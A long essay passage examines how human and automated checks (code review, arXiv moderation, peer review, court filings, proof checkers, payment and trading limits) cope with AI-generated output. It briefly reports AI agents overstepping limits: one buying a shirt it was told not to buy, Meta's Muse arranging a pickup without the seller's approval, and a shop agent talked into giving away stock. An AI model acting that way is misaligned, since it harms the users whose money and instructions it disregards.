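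The opposing view is that agents should merge most changes while people set the rules. The software company StrongDM goes further and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) explains that automated checks replace human review in such a "software factory", but that most teams are in a harder position because people and agents work on the same existing code.

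Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, makes a more moderate case. "Nobody can read all of that line by line," Gill told Kerner, so people skim. Gill would send changes to payments, access rules and database structure to an engineer who knows that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review, but an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review loses the freedom to skip it until their record improves.

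Anthropic has moved toward this second view in its products. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced an AI reviewer, said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, whose agents can review, fix and approve changes under a team's policy, according to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026). The sales page, *Claude Ship*, tells customers to let their teams "spend time on what needs human judgment". *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

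Many developers and their employers prefer the first approach. In a survey by the security company Black Duck, 84% of teams wanted to keep a person involved, and the earlier LeadDev survey found that 57% of organizations require people to review all AI-generated code. But a rule like this can't guarantee careful reading. More than a third of respondents in the company study said that at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Asking reviewers to spend more time may not work either. According to Houck, developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. The typical respondent in the company study already spends six to ten hours a week.

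Approval may not settle who is responsible. LeadDev asked who would be accountable if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and only 14% chose the person who approved it. Someone can therefore be accountable for a change without having reviewed it, and may not understand the code well enough to repair it.

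The second approach depends on recognizing which changes are low-risk, and many organizations seem badly prepared to do that. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 14% said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Just 22% tracked the defects that reach users. Meta can check its automatic approvals against records of reverts and incidents, but a company without such records wouldn't know if its policy was too lax.

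Some organizations are merging unread code without having chosen either approach. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, in which merges with no review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Osmani attributes this to reviewers falling behind, not to a decision to stop reviewing. The figure would mean little if unreviewed merges were rare to begin with, since a rise from 1% to 1.3% is also about 31%. Osmani now also writes for Anthropic's developer blog, where *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) recommends handing the follow-up work on pull requests to an agent.

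### Harm that reviewers don't notice

Reviewers are a better source than any company record on pressure, tiredness and confusing code. But when they complain about quality, they may partly be complaining about a colleague. Cate suspects that some people now say "AI slop" when they mean that they didn't like the code.

Reviewers' answers can't establish how many harmful changes get through. Suppose two reviewers each receive ten faulty changes, and one notices eight and the other two. The second reviewer would report fewer faults and might feel more confident, despite having accepted four times as many faulty changes. If AI made faults harder to spot, reviewers could report fewer of them while letting more through.

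The same problem affects the 78% who said AI had improved their reviews. They can tell when an AI comment points out something they overlooked, but not when they and the AI both missed a fault. The company survey asked about ordinary problems in colleagues' work, not code that someone had planted and disguised.

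## Records of publication and court filing checks

Anyone can check whether a cited paper or court decision exists, whereas a hidden fault in code may never be found. An auditor can therefore go back through texts that reviewers have already accepted and count how many cite sources that do not exist. This count misses other kinds of error, but it is one of the few direct measurements of the faults that reviewers miss in ordinary use.

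What an invented reference reveals about a check depends on whether the check was meant to find it.

| Acceptance point | Checked before acceptance | Left to later readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint server | Whether the paper looks like original research in a suitable field and form | Whether the results are right |
| Peer-reviewed journal or conference | Novelty, method and argument, as a few experts judge them from the text | Whether the data are real, whether others can repeat the work and, usually, whether each reference exists |
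| Court registry | Case number, format, legibility | Everything the document says about facts and law |
| Proof checker | Every logical step | Whether the theorem means what its author intended, and whether it matters |

### arXiv's new rules

Moderators at arXiv can decline a paper for lacking originality or scholarly care, but they don't referee it or send authors comments. arXiv tightened this check four times between October 2025 and October 2026.

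Under the first change, arXiv's computer science section considers review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which arXiv described as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media. arXiv had never officially welcomed either type, but moderators used to make exceptions for interesting papers by known researchers. They stopped because language models had made both types so easy to write.

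The rule saves moderators time by shifting the work to journal and conference reviewers, who are also short of time. Some refused papers are posted elsewhere instead. Stanford's library responded by inviting the university's authors to post theirs in the Stanford Digital Repository, which gives a paper a permanent identifier immediately.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had previously been enough (Gault, 2026). In May it announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The evidence must be incontrovertible, and 404 Media lists examples from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to revise its summary left in the text. An algorithm screens for suspect papers before they are posted, and readers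 can report those it misses (CERN Courier, 2026). After the suspension, arXiv may still ask the author for peer-reviewed work, typically until it has accepted three such papers.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A leftover chatbot remark is indisputable evidence, but an author can easily delete it. The rule will therefore catch people who didn't read their own paper but miss those who tidied up a worthless one. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long because AI changes and users react to whatever arXiv does.

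Meanwhile, submissions kept growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Rejection rates also rose, and the number of papers held back for a closer look rose faster. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers.

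### Two papers a month

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers per calendar month and having three in progress at once. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters, but they did so case by case. Boboris calls the general limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions to arXiv still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September.

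The total could keep rising even if the limit works as written, because most of the papers may come from people it doesn't affect. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each in a month and another 1,000 submit five each, for a total of 35,000. A limit of two papers each would remove 3,000. If the number of people submitting one paper then grew by 10%, the total would return to 35,000.

Co-authors can also take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit who discloses having drafted the post with Claude, says arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Avasthi points out that a paper mill, which produces papers for sale, can rotate its submitters just as easily.

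Comparing October with September may also understate the policy's effect. In 2024, arXiv's submissions rose by about a sixth, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. A similar rise in 2026 would have brought the October total to about 47,000. The limit may therefore have held some papers back, though one earlier year is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern.

The total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether the limit worked. Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement Gault quotes that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks, he said. If the limit stopped most of those low-quality papers, moderators would be better off even with a record number of submissions. arXiv could show whether it did by publishing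 how many people reached the limit, how many of their earlier papers it had rejected and how long an ordinary paper now waits.

The limit affects some people who were causing no trouble. Avasthi mentions a laboratory finishing three papers after two years of work, a student posting the chapters of a thesis and anyone facing a conference deadline. Rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month, so an author whose paper is rejected by mistake also loses half the month's allowance. Authors can avoid this by withdrawing a doubtful paper before a decision, but some will withdraw sound ones. arXiv hopes that authors will send only their strongest work. In Lawford's model, a cap has this effect if authors can tell which of their papers are strongest.

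Avasthi also objects that the limit covers every field, although submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while the total doubled. Avasthi proposes having programs check whether a paper's statistics follow from its deposited data, and giving faster treatment to papers that come with data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. Honest researchers already have most of this material. But an AI agent that can write a paper can also write code and generate plausible data, so such a check would need to test the material, not just confirm that it was included.

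### Invented references in accepted papers

Peer review is supposed to be stricter, but it still misses some invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It reported 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1.1% of the total. At least three reviewers had normally assessed each paper.

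GPTZero used the audit to advertise its reference checker, so it benefits from finding many invented references at a famous conference. Its staff confirmed the flagged references by hand, which should have kept false alarms low, but they had to decide when a garbled reference to a real paper counted as invented. The software may also have missed some invented references. The conference's organizers replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is true, but such a reference does show that no author looked it up.

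Researchers with no commercial interest have found the same problem elsewhere. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, most of them from 2025. More than 100 were among the roughly 3,200 papers in the main proceedings and companion volume of the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, a rate of about 3%.

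The problem is less common in medicine but growing quickly. ChatAI summarizes a study in *The Lancet* in which Columbia University researchers analyzed 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained invented references. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The difference between fields may be real, or it may reflect different criteria for what counts as invented.

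These percentages give the share of accepted papers that had the fault. To calculate the miss rate, an auditor would also need to know how many papers reviewers rejected because of it. GPTZero did check papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026, and reported invented references in about 50 of 300. That sample was small and may not have been typical, so comparing its 17% with the 1.1% at NeurIPS would greatly overstate how often reviewers catch invented references.

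A reviewer who has a few hours for a paper is probably right to skip most of the bibliography, since a program can look up every reference in minutes. Conferences could run one before anyone reads the submission. But authors can run the same check first and fix what it flags, a problem arXiv also has when it checks for leftover chatbot remarks. Invented references could then almost disappear without the papers getting any better.

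### A machine-written paper passes review

Reviewers have also judged entire papers written by AI. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The system chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People gave it a broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger number it completed.

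The conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers agreed to the test beforehand, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The organizers told reviewers that up to three of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the usual level for acceptance at the workshop and higher than the averages of 55% of the human-written papers. The other two scored too low for acceptance. Sakana withdrew the highest-scoring paper before publication, as it had agreed, so the organizers never made a final decision on it and could still have rejected it.

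The high-scoring paper reported a genuine negative result, that a method for training neural networks had failed to help, and the workshop had asked for such results. Workshops are much easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it. They also found mistakes in the system's work, including a reference that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong person.

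The test had one success in three attempts, which is too small a sample to estimate an acceptance rate, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Still, warned reviewers gave good scores to a paper that no person had written. Whether that counts as a false accept depends on the venue's purpose. If a workshop exists to circulate useful findings, a correct machine-written paper belongs there. If it exists partly so that researchers can discuss work with the people who did it, the reviewers lacked information they needed, because they couldn't tell from the text alone whether a person had done the work.

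### Invented citations in court

Courts have much better records of invented references than conferences do, because judges describe them in public decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a database. It had 486 cases worldwide in October 2025 (Cronkite News, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two-thirds are from the United States. In Britain, where fewer court documents are easy to search, one barrister had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

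The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models. Lawyers haven't stopped using them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey of law firms' summer trainees in which 96% said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

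The true fall is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The database held 2,184 cases on October 12, according to the legal software company Vaquill, so it gained 150 in the following six weeks. Only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier periods. The third-quarter figure may therefore keep rising. Judges also take weeks or months to rule, so a decision in September may concern a document from the spring.

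Errors may also be getting harder to notice. A search will show that a cited case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Charlotin's database includes some invented arguments, but only those that appear in a court's decision.

Invented citations are rare in court filings. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* put the rate at about one documented example for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. The true rate is higher because some inventions go unnoticed, and it is much higher among people who draft with chatbots. But even at 100 times the documented rate, if a court checked one filing from each case with a program that caught every invention and wrongly flagged 1% of sound filings, only about a fifth of the flags would be correct. Clerks could still manage the flags if they could settle each one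 with a quick search, which is another advantage of checking for a fault that anyone can confirm.

### Who finds them

Opposing lawyers usually seem to be the first to find invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point them out and that judges sometimes discover them. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 US cases involving lawyers drew on suspicions raised by the opposing side, the court's own investigation or both. Neither source gives the share found by each. Clerks play little part because they check filings for form.

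Opposing lawyers have an incentive that conference reviewers lack, because finding errors that discredit the other side's document helps them win the case. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark dispute, the opposing lawyers found 13 invented citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

This safeguard fails if the opponent is careless too. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the opposing lawyers in Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal, learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation, so the court refused to compensate them. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi case, both sides filed invented citations. Local lawyers had signed documents that out-of-state colleagues had prepared, and nobody noticed the citations were invented until the judge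 checked, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*.

Judges can also miss invented citations. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge adopted an order that a lawyer had drafted with invented citations, and an appeals court later threw it out. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, expects more such cases because busy judges rely on lawyers to draft orders, according to Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The risk is greatest in uncontested matters, where no opponent reads the draft.

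### Certificates and sanctions

Rule 11 already holds lawyers responsible for what they file, but some courts now specify what lawyers must check. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A certificate is easy to sign, and an AI model can add it to a draft along with the invented cases. It may still remind an honest lawyer to check at the right moment and make it harder for a careless one to plead ignorance. The lawyer must also check the cases against actual court records, not another AI tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which specialist legal research products gave invented or false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer products are probably better, but lawyers can search real records for free through Free Law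 Project, where Hicks writes.

Penalties have become heavier. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer in Noland had to pay $10,000. The judge in Withers removed every lawyer on both sides. In Flycatcher, the lawyer kept filing false citations after being caught, and the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports on the wider trend.

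It is hard to say how much these penalties have contributed to the recent fall. Lawyers read about them and have careers to protect. But according to Hicks, most of the known cases involve people representing themselves, who may go to court once in their lives and may never have heard of Mata. Better models protect those people even if they don't know about the penalties, which supports Charlotin's explanation. Separate quarterly figures for lawyers and people representing themselves would help, because penalties should reduce lawyers' cases more.

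### A government report with invented sources

A commissioned report often has no opponent to check it. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report for which it was paying the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system that automatically penalizes job seekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. The department had accepted the report without noticing that some of its sources did not exist.

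Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published version of Deloitte's report credited a law professor at the university with a book that was outside the professor's field and that Rudge had never heard of. Rudge went on to find about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, the Associated Press reported that October. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to refund the last installment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

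Rudge caught the first error through personal knowledge that the department's staff were unlikely to have, but a library search would have shown them that the book was missing. The department had more reason to search than most readers, since it was relying on the report to judge a system that can stop people's benefits. It may have assumed that its fee covered the checking. No one knows how many other commissioned reports have the same fault, because many never become public and few readers know the subject as well as Rudge did.

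### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can use a program to do the most laborious part of checking a proof. To use the proof checker Lean, they write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every term has an exact definition. A small core program, called the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof. Mathematicians can insert a placeholder for an unfinished step, but Lean then marks the result as incomplete. Lean can also list every assumption on which a theorem depends.

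The kernel checks the thousandth proof as strictly as the first, no matter who or what wrote it. A journal that receives ten times as many formal proofs needs more computing time but no more referees to check the logic. A bug in the kernel could still let it accept an invalid proof, so its designers keep it small and other people write independent versions.

Lean can't check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that a and b are always equal, and writes this as a − b = 0. If a and b are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The formal statement is then true whenever a is no larger than b. Lean will accept a proof of this weaker claim, and an AI system searching for any valid proof is likely to find the easier proof.

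Something similar happened in 2025 with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a correct Lean proof for problem 124 on a public list of Erdős's questions. Terence Tao explained afterwards that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle had solved the problem as written on the list, not the harder one that Erdős presumably had in mind.

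A referee still has to compare the formal statement, including the definitions it relies on, with the intended one, but this is usually far less reading than the proof. A proof hundreds of pages long may have a one-page statement, which the referee can read more closely than a reviewer of an ordinary paper can read the whole text.

The referee also has to decide whether the theorem is worth publishing. Lean will certify that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a solution to a famous problem, and an AI agent could send a journal thousands of correct but uninteresting theorems. An editor could not reject them for errors and would have to choose among them on interest alone.

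## Rules and loss records for payments and trades

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the bank's software can confirm that the card is genuine and has enough credit, but not that the cardholder wanted the item. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid without establishing that the theorem is the one its author had in mind.

### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy an electric kettle that costs less than $60 and will arrive by Friday. The agent orders one for $55 that won't arrive until the following Tuesday. Several parties could have stopped the order, but most of them didn't know about the Friday deadline.

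| Step | Who can refuse | What they can see of the shopper's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent or its provider | The whole request |
| Checkout | The merchant | The basket, the address and the account |
| Authentication | The shopper, or the issuer if an identity check fails | The shopper sees an order summary; the issuer sees only the result of the check |
| Authorization | The issuer's software | Amount, merchant and card history |
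| Settlement | Normally nobody, though the merchant can still cancel the order | Nothing new |
| Dispute | The issuer, then the card network if the merchant objects | Whatever records each side sends |

At authorization, the issuer (the cardholder's bank) approves or declines a payment based on a score of how likely it is to be fraudulent. Settlement, which moves the money to the merchant's bank, usually follows a day or more later.

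The risk score is meant to detect thieves. The issuer has no reason to decline the kettle order, because it uses the shopper's own card, a familiar address and a modest sum. A correct order may look more suspicious if a program places it unusually fast or from an unfamiliar computer. Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that agents' purchases often match the patterns older fraud systems are set to block. Some merchants also refuse agents deliberately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets.

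A dispute may not settle what the shopper wanted. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a valid access token, a digital pass that the user approved weeks earlier for a different task.

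Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections murky. One reason is that US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, but use counts as unauthorized only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A shopper who gave an agent access to the card may have given it apparent authority, even for a purchase the shopper had forbidden.

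### Signed purchase authority

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches evidence of the shopper's wishes to the purchase. Eco, a payments company, dates the current version, 0.2, to April 2026. The protocol uses two linked digital records. The merchant checks a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the payment firms check a payment mandate, which covers what the agent may pay for. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code, not a language model, must display the terms to the shopper and collect the signature.

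If the shopper is present, they approve the final order. A short code calculated from that order ties both mandates to it. If the agent then swaps the kettle for another model, the code no longer matches and the merchant must refuse.

If the shopper is away, they sign limits in advance, such as a kettle for at most $60, delivered by Friday. The agent later signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant and payment firms check the order against the limits relevant to them. In the kettle example, the merchant could have rejected the order because the kettle would arrive late.

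This works only if the limits are right. The agent drafts them from the shopper's request, and the specification doesn't cover how. If the agent leaves out the delivery date and the shopper signs without noticing, the record is good evidence that the shopper accepted late delivery. The scheme therefore still relies on a person reading a summary, which carries the same risk of approval fatigue as any other prompt. Some wishes, such as a kettle that isn't too noisy, are also hard to express as a rule that a merchant's software can test.

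An agent could also buy several kettles by reusing one permission, so AP2 forbids it to present a second set of open limits until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A merchant can't tell from its own records whether the agent has already used the permission at another shop. A payment firm could tell only if both purchases pass through it and it keeps count.

A draft from EMVCo, the body that maintains technical standards for card payments, proposes a shared record that payment firms could consult and update before, during and after a purchase. The record is meant for cases such as repeat orders and budgets that cover many purchases. EMVCo took comments on the draft until the end of September 2026. No firm has to adopt it yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

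### Identifying the agent

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* addresses a simpler problem. It describes a cryptographic method that merchants can use to tell Visa-approved agents from other bots. This should reduce false rejects, but an approved agent can still buy the wrong product.

Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies an agent and limits its purchases. According to Eco, the issuer requests a substitute card number for one agent, with a maximum spend per session, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry time. Mastercard's network checks these limits before it approves a payment. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a way to know that an agent is doing what the user asked "and nothing more".

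Public evidence of use comes mostly from first transactions and pilots. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026, according to ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*. Visa reports that all payments in its Agentic Ready program used passkeys, which confirm the cardholder's identity. Lumar's *AP2* describes use of the AP2 protocol as still in early pilots as of July 2026. These reports show that the systems can complete a purchase, but not whether they block purchases that break the user's instructions. To find out, the firms would have to test the systems with such purchases.

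### What shopping agents ask before they buy

The best-known consumer agents currently ask the user to approve every purchase. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for US Pro subscribers. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the agent to use only after the user approves (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved.

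Meta's agent, Muse, needs separate approval for each purchase even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). One of its payment methods creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so neither Muse nor anyone who takes control of it can spend more on that card. The user still has to check the order for mistakes because, as GeekRadar points out, the price can be correct even when the shoes are the wrong size.

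A face scan confirms who approved the order but doesn't show whether they read it. Some of Yan's participants approved purchases they had never requested, and OpenAI and Meta haven't published how often their users do the same.

These approvals may also be temporary. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over completely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Shoppers seem less eager to do so. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

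The publicly known losses are small. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a near miss. In Toronto, Meta's Muse agent arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from a seller who was away. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the seller, Matt Robb, had allowed Muse to reply to messages but expected to be asked again before any visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

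An agent ran a small shop at *The Wall Street Journal* and decided which customer requests to accept. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The press covers such cases because they are odd, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents lose people's money. Smaller losses, such as a shopper paying $12 for unwanted insurance, may go unnoticed and unreported.

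### Limits on amount

A spending cap limits losses without anyone having to judge whether a purchase is sensible. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day, the day's loss can't exceed $500, however poor the review.

Suppose an attacker takes control of a shopping agent and has it request 20 fraudulent purchases of $200 in one day. A shopper who refuses 60% of them, about the share of overreaching actions that Yan's participants blocked, still approves eight and loses $1,600. With 40 requests, the expected loss doubles to $3,200. With a $500 daily cap, only two $200 purchases go through in either case. An attacker who chose smaller amounts could take at most the full $500.

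A daily spending cap of $500 does not stop a single wrong purchase below that amount, and it blocks a $700 flight that the shopper wants. It also permits a loss of $15,000 over 30 days if nobody notices the fraud. Requiring approval for each purchase can catch small errors, and a cap limits the loss when approval fails, so a shopper has good reason to use both.

Walmart has given Muse its own profile with a spending limit that the shopper sets, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*, but a limit at one retailer can't restrict spending at another. A shopper can set a broader limit by giving the agent a separate wallet with little money in it. The balance is a firm limit as long as the wallet doesn't refill automatically. The payments company MoonPay offers such a wallet for Claude and ChatGPT users, Fortune (2026) reported in July.

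A cap on each purchase is much weaker than a daily cap, since an agent limited to $100 at a time can still spend $5,000 in 50 purchases. The system must also count payments that are still in progress. Otherwise, two $400 orders placed at the same moment could both appear to fit within a $500 cap. A spending cap doesn't prevent every loss. It would not have stopped the newspaper's shop from giving away its stock, and it may not stop an agent from signing a year-long contract with a first payment of $20.

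### The market access rule

Stock markets have used automatic limits on trading programs for much longer. An exchange accepts orders only from its members, mainly brokers, so other traders' programs must send orders through a broker's account. Some brokers used to let clients send orders straight to an exchange without checking them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010.

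Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject certain orders before they reach the market, including those that would take a client or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, those outside set limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The broker doesn't need to know why a program is buying a share, so the rule avoids much of the difficulty that AP2 faces. However, a foolish trade of normal size can still pass the checks.

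### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million as a result of about 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012. The SEC described the cause in an order of October 2013. Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth.

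The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so new orders activated it by accident. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop and had not retested the function.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

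Knight's controls were in the wrong place. It checked customers' orders as they entered its systems, and all 212 were fine, but it didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second at the average rate, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm.

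Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in SMARS, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After trading went wrong, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The case shows that a rule can require a limit without ensuring that a firm connects it properly. Brokers don't publish how many disastrous orders they block, so we can't judge from this case how well such limits usually work.

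A later error at Citigroup allows a more direct comparison of limits and warnings. In May 2022 a London trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader got a pop-up with 711 warnings and could dismiss it without scrolling down to see most of them. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order.

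### Approval by two people

Many companies require a second person to approve large payments or risky changes. Knight had no such rule for installing code. A second technician who compared the eight servers would probably have spotted the difference, because the comparison wouldn't have depended on what the first technician believed.

A second approver helps much less if the same evidence deceives both approvers. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else in the meeting was fake. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200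 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

The faces and voices would probably have convinced a second approver in the same meeting too. Calling the financial officer on a number from the company directory would have provided independent evidence. Similarly, when an agent requests a payment, two managers who read its summary of the invoice may both miss a false bank account number, but a manager who calls the supplier can catch it.

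A payment limit would have helped at Arup even if every approver had believed the meeting was real. The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each. A daily limit of HK$20 million on payments to new recipients would have held up most of the money while somebody outside the meeting decided whether to lift the limit.

### Figures that payment firms could publish

There is little public evidence on how well these checks work for agents' purchases. Payment firms could start by publishing how many purchases agents make and how often cardholders dispute them, compared with purchases people make themselves at similar merchants and prices. They could also report who bore the loss, which The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* (June 2026) listed among the unresolved questions about such payments.

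Issuers could measure false rejects by asking cardholders about a random sample of declined agent purchases, but they first need to know which purchases agents made. EMVCo may develop a standard marker for this but hasn't yet, so many issuers probably can't tell agents' purchases from their customers' own.

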